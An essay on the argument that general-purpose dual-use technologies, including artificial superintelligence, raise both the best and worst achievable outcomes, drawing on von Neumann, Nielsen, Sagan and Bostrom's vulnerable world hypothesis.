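# When one technology brings the greatest benefits and the greatest dangers: vulnerability, irreversible harm and existential risk

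## The argument and its premises

Some technologies expand what people can do in nearly every field. Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have worried that such a technology increases both the greatest good and the greatest harm that people can do. They also argue that its benefits last only as long as civilisation does, and that a single misuse could end civilisation permanently. If they are right, a small chance of that misuse may outweigh large benefits that arrive every year. The argument is part of the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's whole future, and writers have applied it to nuclear physics, biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

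Imagine a device that carries out any request the laws of nature allow, for anyone who owns one. It does what its owner means, quickly and at little cost. A doctor could use it to get a cure for malaria, and a farmer could get a crop that survives drought. Anyone can buy the device, so its owners soon include careless people, people with grudges and a few who want everybody dead. Counting the good and bad requests would be a poor way to decide whether the world should want this device, because nearly all of them would be kind or harmless, but a single one could kill everybody and end all the benefits.

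In stories about granted wishes, the danger often lies in the wording. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, for instance, describes an "Outcome Pump" that a person in a wheelchair might use to get an aged mother out of a burning building. The wish may leave out something the person cares about. The device here does not have this flaw, because its owner gets exactly what they want. It is more like the "oracle advisor" that the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) imagined in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, which understands all present and future science. Nielsen wrote that such an adviser could help people make many wonderful things, and then wondered what dangerous things it could help them make.

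The argument depends heavily on the word "feasible". If no easy way to end civilisation is physically possible, the device cannot supply one, and even its worst owners can do only limited damage. Nobody knows whether such a way is possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves open the closely related question of whether continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless people govern the world very differently. But he thinks it unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that the answer is no.

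### Four terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts how physicists in 1946 investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They concluded, correctly, that it would not. If they had been wrong, the first large test would have been an existential catastrophe. The term also covers some futures in which people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. This definition includes the word "good", so anyone who uses it makes a value judgement. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, considers definitions based on extinction alone and others that use more purely descriptive language.

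Irreversible harm is a broader category than existential risk and includes any loss that no later effort can recover. One example is the extinction of the Neanderthals, to which Bostrom thinks the technological superiority of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed. Humanity survived, but no later human invention has brought the Neanderthals back. By contrast, governments largely dealt with the hole in the ozone layer by agreeing in the Montreal Protocol to control the chemicals responsible.

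The argument concerns technologies that are both general-purpose and dual-use. A general-purpose technology increases what people can do across many fields. Electricity is the standard example, because it powers lamps, factories, hospitals and telephones. Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. The nuclear chain reaction, for example, is the basis of both reactors and bombs. A kitchen knife is dual-use but not general-purpose, so the argument does not cover it.

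### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. General power raises the best and the worst outcomes that people can achieve, and it raises them together.
2. Among many people with access, someone will eventually cause the worst outcome, by intent, incentive or accident.
3. People must sustain benefits year after year, while some harms need happen only once.
4. Protection does not keep pace with new dangers by default.

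These premises imply that a small chance of irreversible harm can outweigh large continuing benefits, and that the default way of developing such technology must change.

The case for premise 1 goes back to John von Neumann, who held in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. Nielsen makes the same point about biology, where people who learn to control a system well enough to improve outcomes can very often use the same control to make them worse. He calls this a heuristic and treats the balance between good and bad as an empirical question about the universe. Premise 1 holds even if benefits grow faster than harms, so long as the worst achievable outcome keeps getting worse and eventually becomes bad enough to be irreversible.

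Premise 2 covers disaster through intent, incentives and accident, and each has a partial historical example. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, is an example of intent. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes how its leaders, after failing to win political power in 1990, moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. Bostrom calls actors who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Incentives can create danger even when nobody wants to destroy civilisation. Rival states build weapons that threaten total destruction because the threat deters attack, but they must then live with the chance that someone carries it out. Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954, is an example of accident. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged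 how one isotope of lithium would behave. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

These events show that the motives and mistakes exist, but none came near to ending civilisation, so they do not show that the worst outcome is certain. The words "many" and "eventually" matter a great deal in this premise, which is far more plausible for a device that anyone can buy than for one that three careful laboratories keep under guard for a year.

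Premise 3 is about time. A cure for malaria helps people only as long as a society exists to make and distribute it, and this holds for every later generation. Extinction, however, is permanent without anyone having to maintain it. Nielsen notes that nuclear weapons have not been used in war in the 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and asks whether humanity will go another 81 years, or a thousand, without using them. A full-scale war would have to happen only once, so it has to be avoided every year.

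One reasonable objection is that some good things might also need to happen only once. Greaves discusses the idea of an "existential eucatastrophe", a name that Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2015 for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. If a single achievement could make civilisation permanently safe, the asymmetry would shrink. Nielsen doubts this, because he thinks each new power brings the problem back and any society, human or posthuman, has to keep supplying safety. The objection narrows premise 3 but does not remove it. Nobody would be left to undo extinction, whereas people in even a very safe society could still make mistakes. The eucatastrophe would also have to happen before extinction did.

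On premise 4, Bostrom observes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent", so a danger remains until somebody finds a protection against it. Nielsen adds that defence against a new threat often requires coordination across a whole society, which happens at the pace of institutional change, while discovery happens at the pace of technology. The premise denies only that protection arrives by itself, so adequate protection may still be possible.

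*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* states the conclusion bluntly: a small chance of catastrophic or existential risk can easily outweigh even a highly positive expected effect of technology on human welfare. Whether it does depends on how small the chance is and how much the future is worth. The default that must change is one Nielsen says he held for most of his life: science does good on balance, so people should pursue it aggressively and restrict only the obviously harmful applications. A government that follows this rule bans leaded petrol but doesn't restrict the chemistry behind it. A different default might mean deciding who may own the device, refusing certain requests, or building defences before the first sale; the conclusion does not amount to a ban.

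### Facts, values and missing premises

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are claims about the world, so evidence bears on them, but it cannot settle them in the ordinary way. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that Bostrom's hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, which are far too many to explore, and that the most direct way to show that an invention could end civilisation would be to build it. People therefore rely on analogy and trained intuition. Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists, who have seen how much power matter can hold, find the danger easier to believe in than economists do. But experts have also underestimated new technologies. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, declared that the atomic bomb would never go off.

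Premise 3 combines a fact, that extinction is permanent, with a value judgment about how much the loss of all later benefits should weigh against benefits to people alive now. The conclusion depends on that judgment. The essay *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (Quillette, 2026) starts from the view that progress inevitably yields developments with huge benefits and high extinction risks. It recommends seizing the benefits anyway, because they amount to "life in unprecedented abundance". A reader could accept every fact in the essay and still disagree with this advice over how much abundance is worth the risk of losing everything.

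Each premise is also necessary, as we can see from the device. If premise 1 were false, the power to help could be separated from the power to harm. A manufacturer could then sell a version that grants only kind requests, and buyers would give up nothing by choosing it, so they would have no need to weigh the benefits against the dangers.

Even if the worst request is possible, a sceptic might reply that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so it is enough to watch the few who do. Nielsen concedes that this is fair, but answers that a great many people want power over others, and that competition for such power can push them towards very dangerous capabilities. The limited spread of nuclear weapons gives the sceptic some support. By Bostrom's count, only nine states have them, and no non-state actor is believed ever to have had one. But the materials for nuclear weapons are difficult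 and expensive to produce, and the device would remove that obstacle.

Without premise 3, every harm would be repairable. Asbestos and leaded petrol injured people on a vast scale, but society restricted them and carried on. If an owner of the device could do only harm of that kind, an economist could weigh its benefits against its harms, even a terrible decade, and the benefits might well be far greater.

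The case for the device is strongest against premise 4, since its owners can ask for shields as well as weapons. If a protection always existed and always came first, a plague made with the device would fail because the population would already be immune. Experience partly supports this hope. Nielsen accepts that societies have mostly allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose, and that this worked for thousands of inventions. He doubts that it will keep working if dangers arrive faster than institutions can adapt, and he notes that nothing in nature requires defence to be as easy as attack.

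Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is more optimistic than these premises. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even with policing and global governance as limited as they are today. Anyone who accepts it has reason to keep the existing default. Nielsen also regards the friendly and the vulnerable world as the ends of a continuum, which seems right. Each premise can be partly true, so the case for changing the default can be stronger or weaker by degrees.

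### Where the idea comes from

Several writers contributed to the argument. Von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped to develop the American atomic bomb, published his essay in *Fortune* in June 1955, with nuclear weapons and climate control chiefly in mind. In 1978 the astronomer Carl Sagan discussed the suggestion that technical civilisations always destroy themselves, which would explain why none has visited Earth, and called such despair "quite premature". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 that new technologies could put mass destruction within reach of individuals, and the astronomer Martin Rees made a related case in his book *Our Final Century* (2003). Nielsen credits Bostrom's 2019 paper with the first in-depth analysis of the idea. In his own essays, from 2023 to 2026, Nielsen added the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple procedure with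 which a small group could cause catastrophe. He also applied the argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) expects superintelligence to be "both the most dangerous and the most enabling technology" that humanity has developed.

Premise 3 has the least certain origin. Bertrand Russell came close to it in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, quoted in LessWrong's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*: "It is not enough to make war rare". He said great wars had to stop altogether, or the destruction he feared would come. In *The Great Asymmetry* (1998), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that people build complex things slowly and can destroy them in moments. His argument is about speed and allows for survivors to rebuild, whereas premise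 3 includes harms that would leave nobody to do so.

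## Why the power to help and the power to harm grow together

The first premise is that general power raises both the best and the worst outcomes people can achieve. Von Neumann made the fullest early case for it in a 1955 essay. He argued that since the eighteenth century, better machines and faster communications had mostly let people do larger things in the same time, because human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities. Political and economic units grew, and for two centuries there was enough territory to absorb the resulting tensions. By 1955 the largest technologies had effects on a global scale, which left no room to expand.

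His most developed example is control of the climate, which he expected within a few decades. Spreading a very thin layer of coloured material on an ice field would make the ice reflect less sunlight and melt, and he estimated that this would cost roughly as much as building a railway system. The same understanding of the atmosphere might let people weaken hurricanes or wage climatic warfare. Even peaceful use could help one country and damage another, because warming or cooling changes sea levels and rainfall, and he thought it far from obvious which regions would gain and which would lose.

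Von Neumann called technology "neutral all through" because it provides means of control that people can use for any purpose. He also held that the more useful a technique could be, the more destabilising it can be. This is largely a matter of scale. A method that brings rain to a continent is worth much more than one that waters a field, but a mistake or a quarrel over it also affects the whole continent.

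Calling a technology destabilising is a weaker claim than calling it catastrophic. He worried most about war between states, at a time when even a minor advance in nuclear weapons might prove decisive before anyone could devise a countermeasure. His argument shows why greater technological power brings larger disturbances, but it doesn't show that any of them would be impossible to recover from.

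He argued that nobody can separate useful techniques from harmful ones, and cited governments' efforts to keep secret military science apart from open science. In his experience, those efforts worked for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within about a decade. A lead of a few years may be all an army wants from secrecy, but protection against a catastrophe has to last.

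He based this judgement on experience and offered no systematic evidence for it. Some of his forecasts failed. He thought that within a few decades energy might be free and people would be intervening in the climate on a scale that was hard to imagine. These errors concern particular technologies and dates, so they don't refute his general argument, but they are a reason to be careful with his claim that separation is "never possible".

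### Nielsen's two curves

Nielsen (2024) graphed this idea in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* One curve shows how much good an individual or small group can do, the other shows how much damage they can do, and both rise as people understand the world more deeply. In his 2026 essay, Nielsen placed the insecticide DDT, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and even climate change fairly low on the damage curve, because they are serious but do not threaten civilisation. Nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics are higher on the curve.

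Cost matters as well as scale. Nielsen writes that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

In his account, the power to help and the power to harm grow together because the same understanding can be used for either. His main example is quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the 1920s to explain the behaviour of atoms and light. In this theory, an electron in an atom can have only certain energies. In a solid, these energies spread into bands with gaps between them, and the gaps largely determine whether the material conducts electricity. Engineers who understand this can add traces of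 other elements to silicon to control when it conducts, which makes transistors and computer chips possible. Chemists use the same theory to explain how atoms bond, so it also underlies modern materials and much of molecular biology. Physicists also applied it to the atomic nucleus, and that work helped produce nuclear weapons.

Nielsen claims that nobody could have had the benefits of quantum mechanics without the harmful consequences. He asks whether humanity should have given it up to avoid the atomic bomb, and observes that some people would say yes but many would not. His claim is convincing about the theory itself, since the same principles govern electrons and nuclei, and a ban on learning them would also have prevented the development of computers.

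The argument is less convincing about what people later did with the theory. A factory can make transistors without any nuclear physics. The bomb also depended a good deal on experiment. Chemists discovered fission in the laboratory, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it in 1939 in largely classical terms, comparing the nucleus to a drop of liquid. Nielsen himself notes that the main obstacle to a home-made bomb is the supply of fissile material, which the nuclear states still control fairly well. Governments can therefore restrict access to a dangerous material even when they cannot restrict the knowledge of how to use it. Quantum mechanics made nuclear weapons easier to discover and understand, but building thousands of them was a separate decision.

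Nielsen calls the curves in his graph "heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models" and accepts that very different stories are possible. Nobody has measured the greatest harm that a small group could have done in each decade, so the shape of the curve for harm is a guess based on a handful of cases.

### What has to be true

The claim that benefit and harm grow together can mean that both rise, that they rise equally, or that nobody can separate them. A small model helps show how much of this the argument requires. Let K be how much people understand, B the size of the best outcome they can achieve, W the size of the worst, and T the size of harm beyond which recovery is impossible.

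Suppose that B = 100K and W = K. The best outcome is then always a hundred times as large as the worst, but W still reaches T when K does. The argument therefore does not require B and W to grow at the same rate, and evidence that technology has done far more good than harm does not refute it.

Now suppose that W = 0.9T × K/(K + 1). This curve also rises for as long as people keep learning, but it levels off below 0.9T. In such a world, the worst possible disaster gets worse every decade, but people can always recover from it. Both curves can therefore keep rising without an unrecoverable disaster becoming possible, as long as the harmful curve doesn't cross T. Nielsen draws a similar line on his graph, at the point where ordinary people could cause a catastrophe. Asking whether the curve ever reaches that line is the same as asking whether a recipe for ruin exists.

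The argument also needs some version of the claim that people cannot separate the two powers, since a device that granted only kind requests would pose no dilemma. It still holds if separation is possible but expensive, incomplete or temporary, because somebody then has to maintain the separation and may fail. Von Neumann's estimate that separation lasts about five years is easily short enough for the argument to hold.

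### Smoke detectors, vaccines and asteroids

A smoke detector seems to be a clear exception to the premise. At worst it misses a fire or sounds a false alarm, and an arsonist gains no power by owning one. Vaccines are similar, because although they can have side effects, having a large supply of measles vaccine gives a person almost no new way to hurt anybody. These products are counterexamples to the idea that every technology helps and harms equally. Von Neumann's remark about separation is also too sweeping if it extends to finished products.

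But both products do one narrow job. The knowledge behind a vaccine is more general, since anyone who learns how immunity works also learns something about how it fails. Smoke detectors exist because fire is dangerous. Fire cooks food and heats homes, but it also burns down cities, and nobody has found a way to keep only the benefits, so people have built protections around it. Nielsen reports that by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials and systems that detect and respond to fires. He compares the fire code to the childhood vaccine schedule because people provide both kinds of safety collectively. On this view, smoke detectors are part of the protection required to use fire, a general-purpose technology that fits the premise well.

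Asteroid deflection is more troubling, because its whole purpose is to protect people. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued that any method of pushing a large asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto a collision course. They accepted that aiming at the Earth would be harder than missing it, but not by orders of magnitude. As the magazine Skeptic recounts, Sagan called this the "asteroid deflection dilemma" and compared it to the fate of Camarina, an ancient Greek city in Sicily. Its people drained a marsh to improve public health, and enemies the marsh had kept out then destroyed them.

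The article estimated that an impact large enough to devastate civilisation happens about once in 500,000 years and might kill 1.5 billion people. The chance of one in the next century was therefore about 1 in 5,000. The estimated deaths average 3,000 a year, compared with about 3 million a year from smoking at the time.

Even the search for dangerous asteroids would increase both the power to help and the power to harm. When Sagan and Ostro wrote, astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids a kilometre or more across, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough for anyone to redirect it at the Earth. Sagan and Ostro estimated that there were about 2,000 in all. With a nearly complete catalogue, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one. They supported the search anyway, because it was cheap and would show how serious the natural danger was.

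The natural risk, on their figures, is about 1 in 500,000 a year. Even a deflection system that removed all of it would make the world more dangerous if it created a greater yearly chance that somebody would cause an equally bad impact, on purpose or by mistake. It is hard to see how anyone could show that this chance was below 1 in 500,000. Sagan and Ostro answered readers who doubted that a ruler would ever cause an impact deliberately by pointing out that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive.

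They recommended waiting to build a deflection system until astronomers had found a threat. A good survey would probably give decades of warning, so little safety would be lost by waiting. Long-period comets are an exception, since they might give only a few months' warning. They judged, however, that a defence against these comets was probably beyond the world's means and would create worse risks.

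Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis for charitable donors, gives several reasons to think the danger is smaller. An asteroid aimed at the Earth would take weeks or months to arrive, and other countries could see it coming and push it away. NASA's DART mission changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. A push of that kind takes much less precision than an attack, because a defender only has to make the asteroid miss the Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target. Any group capable of such an attack could also get a different weapon of mass destruction more cheaply.

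These points make it likely that Sagan and Ostro overstated the danger, at least while people live only on the Earth. They also show that the same equipment can be better suited to helping than to harming. The remark about cheaper weapons is less comforting, because it assumes that other technologies already offer easier ways to kill on a vast scale.

A smoke detector and an asteroid deflection system both exist to protect people, but the deflection system is much more dangerous because it controls much more. A detector senses smoke and makes a noise, while a deflection system steers an object that, if it were 1.5 kilometres across, would hit the Earth with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT.

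### A technology that speeds up all science

Each of these technologies belongs to one or a few fields. A system that did research better than people could contribute to nearly all fields at once by increasing understanding, which drives both of Nielsen's curves. This makes artificial superintelligence the strongest candidate for a technology at both extremes. It might find both a treatment for a disease and a new way to cause one.

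Nielsen draws this as a sharp upward bend in the curves. He points out that a "very slow-moving species" discovered all the dangers known today, and that superintelligence might discover new ones ten or a hundred times as fast. As early signs of what machines can do, he cites AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that lays out computer chips in hours rather than the weeks or months engineers need, and a Go program so strong that Ke Jie, one of the best human players ever, called it a "God of Go". Both systems are narrow, so they show that machines can surpass experts at particular tasks but not that one machine could do so across all of science.

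An obedient superintelligence would not remove the problem, because it would obey a doomsday cult as well as a hospital. Developers could build it to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that such restrictions would last. "Understand the world as well as possible" is a clear goal, and developers can check progress against nature. But people have to agree on which truths are too dangerous to share, and armies, companies and open-source groups would draw the line in different places. He concludes that an unrestricted system is much easier to build than a restricted one.

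This argument is more specific than von Neumann's, and it is a good one, but it proves less than it might seem to. Countries already restrict poisons and explosives without agreeing exactly where the boundary lies, and the restrictions still prevent many deaths. Software is harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another.

Many scientists object that science is limited by the need to run experiments, obtain materials and wait for results, not by intelligence. Some facts emerge only after years of observation, so they think a vast number of brilliant artificial scientists might add surprisingly little. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues similarly in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that faster computers don't speed up this testing because it depends on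 the pace of events in the physical world. His description of AI systems as confined to narrow, well-defined tasks is now badly out of date, but his argument about testing does not depend on it.

Nielsen accepts that some of these limits will remain. He expects superintelligence to remove many others, for instance by using robots to gather much more data, and then to run into new ones. No existing system settles the disagreement, so estimates of the speed-up should span a wide range.

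Bottlenecks would slow harmful discoveries as well as helpful ones, though perhaps not to the same degree. A new medicine has to pass trials, win approval and reach millions of patients, while somebody who wants to do harm can skip the trials. In other cases the limits favour safety, as when a bomb-maker has a design but cannot get the fissile material. The objection is therefore mainly about how fast the curves rise, and much less about how high they eventually go. Speed still matters a great deal, because institutions need time to respond. Nielsen admits that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the problem to future generations.

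### The case for optimism

Many people who are hopeful about technology need not deny the first premise, though they often seem to. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that good prevails over bad by some distance and that technology plays a key role in this. This is a claim about the overall balance, so a small improvement in a bad world is not enough. His example is a future in which nothing changes except that everybody gets an extra ice cream each week. An optimist in his sense can also believe that there is a serious risk of losing the good things people now have.

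Optimism is therefore compatible with the premise. The balance of good over bad depends on everything that happens, while W in the model depends only on the worst thing that could happen, so both can grow for centuries. An optimist and a worrier may agree about hospitals, harvests and computers and disagree only about a disaster that has not occurred.

Danaher concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism, such as the belief that technology is bound to save people, are not defensible because the knowledge needed to justify them is out of reach. He thinks a modest form may be defensible, which holds that people can help make the future good by acting well and that believing this encourages them to try. Von Neumann had this modest kind of hope. He thought humanity had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble", and would need patience, flexibility and intelligence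 to do so again.

Pinker argues that norms and institutions shape how people use technology, and that gloomy forecasts leave them out. His main example is freedom of thought. Western societies have become freer over the centuries as their technology improved, whereas they should have become less free if better technology led to repression. Religious courts burned heretics when people wrote with quills, and Britain jailed Bertrand Russell for his pacifism in the age of the wireless. Today the most technologically advanced countries in the West tend to score highest on democracy and human rights. Their governments have long been able to put a camera in every bar and bedroom, but they lack the will to do it and their citizens would not accept it.

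Pinker also recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned his class not to work on speech recognition, because he thought its only conceivable use was government surveillance. People now use it to dictate messages and to caption films for deaf viewers. The story counts against confident prophecies of doom, as Pinker intends. It also supports von Neumann, since even an expert could not tell in advance whether a technique was mainly useful or mainly harmful.

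But repression is a favourable case for Pinker. A police state needs many thousands of people to cooperate, so the attitudes of the majority largely decide whether it can exist, and a later generation can dismantle it. Norms are much weaker protection against a harm that one person could cause alone.

Over the past four centuries, science has greatly increased what individuals can do, yet violence between people has fallen. Nielsen suggests that cooperation, empathy and better institutions may have kept the effective power to do harm roughly level as the tools improved. He regards this as one of the great achievements of civilisation, but does not expect it to continue without a great deal more work.

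His example of the remaining danger is Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Norway is a peaceful democracy with strong institutions, but its institutions did not prevent the murders. How many people he killed depended partly on how quickly the police reached him and on what weapons one man could obtain.

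## What a vulnerable world is

Bostrom asks what would happen if a discovery removed the practical limits on how much harm a killer like Breivik could do. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

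That condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Murder is an everyday example, since it still happens in the best-run countries.
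2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states think their vital security is at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilisation if they could.

The hypothesis could be true even if civilisation survives, since people might change how they govern themselves before the dangerous capabilities arrive.

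Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by about 15 per cent at most in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

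Survivors of an event on this scale might rebuild, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom set the threshold there because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in government, and people might accept such changes to prevent something well short of extinction. He also describes a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe occurs by default at some level of technology. The argument about irreversible loss depends on the stricter version, or at least on some reason to think a devastated civilisation would never recover. Evidence that a technology could kill a billion people supports the ordinary hypothesis much more strongly than it supports the strict one.

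Bostrom doesn't try to prove either version. He offers the hypothesis as a way of working out what would follow if it were true.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. "Technology" here includes scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people, as well as machines.

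Humanity as a whole has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. But he suggests that other people's inventions have amounted to a black ball for some societies, as European technologies of ocean travel and conquest did for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

In his main illustration, Bostrom changes one fact in the history of physics and imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce.

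In this imagined history, Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. He needs other physicists to stop publishing on the subject, but few will agree unless he tells them why, and each explanation spreads the secret further. Even if they all agreed, their silence would only delay the same discovery by others, because as physics advanced, any inventive student could have the idea that once took a genius.

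Szilard then turns to the government, as he did in real life with Albert Einstein's help, and President Roosevelt tries to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The government has to close university departments without telling the public why. Physicists who have lost their jobs try to guess the secret, and some of them succeed. One tells a colleague the secret to impress him, while another publishes it because he thinks the ban is wrong. Something like this happened in the late 1970s, when an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Even if every American kept quiet, physicists abroad would make the same discovery.

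The last option is to confiscate the ingredients. No modern society can do without metal, so the government bans glass and seizes batteries. But broken glass lies everywhere, and some people have hidden batteries. Voters are unlikely to accept such measures until several cities have been destroyed. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police may execute anyone who has forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society breaks into factions that fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb. The survivors' descendants are in danger again as soon as they relearn how to make glass and electric current.

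Bostrom makes every remedy in his story difficult by choosing ingredients that are already in every home and a weapon against which there may be no defence. Governments have done much better with real nuclear weapons because they can control the materials. The story therefore gives no evidence of how likely such an invention is. It does give us good reason to think that humanity's safety in the 1940s depended on a fact of nature that no one had chosen and no one knew when the research began.

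### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of a technology that makes mass destruction too easy. Whether an invention belongs in this group depends on both how easy it is and how much harm one use does. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. If it were a single bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a biological agent that could kill billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. An easier weapon can do less harm per use and still be devastating, since in a large population many people would use it.

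Civilisation can also be vulnerable when only a few governments have the weapon, if they have strong reasons to use it first. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could strike back after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find, and this removed most of the advantage of attacking first. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first might have expected to survive almost unharmed. Each government would have known that the other was making the same calculation, and fear of being attacked could have been enough to start a war that neither wanted.

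The real Cold War may have come closer to this than most people realised. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for a time the Navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war between one in three and one in two. But some scholars, including John Mueller, believe the danger was always very low.

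In another kind of vulnerable world, a great many people each do a little harm, and together they devastate civilisation. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive than the real one, so that the emissions expected to warm the Earth by about 3°C warm it by 15 or 20°C. No single driver or factory could cause the disaster, and each would have a reason to carry on. If it took half of humanity to cause such a disaster, he thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent of a person's income might be enough to tempt that many people.

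The remaining danger is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realised that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. A 1946 report on the same question still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had also done calculations, but its yield was almost twice their upper limit of 8 megatons.

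Bostrom imagines that the physicists had instead been wrong about the atmosphere. He calls this disaster "Castle Bravissimo", but he doubts that it would have been purely an accident. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. The disaster would then be partly the result of the race. Bostrom counts a disaster as a pure accident only if the people involved would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the risks.

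His cleaner example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic substance called strange matter. Physicists put the chance of this close to zero, but their analysis could contain a mistake. It might give odds of one in a billion but have a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If the true risk given such a flaw is one in ten thousand, the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. These numbers are invented, but they show why a very small estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it.

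### The price of refusing

The urn's colours do not suit a general-purpose technology well. A technology like the wish-granting device would be the whitest ball in the urn and might also be black, so people could not simply take the white balls and leave the black ones. Calling it grey would also mislead, because grey suggests something middling, such as a useful chemical that pollutes rivers.

This matters because people lose nothing by refusing a purely harmful invention. In the easy nukes story, nobody would miss the bomb itself, but stopping it would be terrible because people would have to give up glass and batteries. Bostrom's real example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium. He advises scientists not to develop it, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for easier access to bomb material. That choice is fairly simple, but giving up the device would mean giving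 up its cure for malaria and everything else it could supply. Nielsen's question about whether humanity should have given up quantum mechanics is difficult for the same reason. Even a tiny chance of disaster is reason enough to reject something useless, but to decide about something very valuable, people also need to know how large the chance is and how much they would lose by refusing.

Halting technological development completely would require almost all inventive activity in the world to stop. Bostrom thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

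*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* uses this drawback to argue for taking risks. It describes an urn with one black ball and one white ball, where the white ball is a complete antidote to the black one. If people draw nothing, they stagnate until a natural disaster kills them. If each century of human life is worth 1 and stagnation would last N centuries, refusing to draw is worth N. If people draw both balls, one after the other, they have an even chance of extinction or lasting safety. After t centuries the gamble has an expected value of t/2, which is greater than N once t is more than 2N, so the gamble eventually looks better however long stagnation might last.

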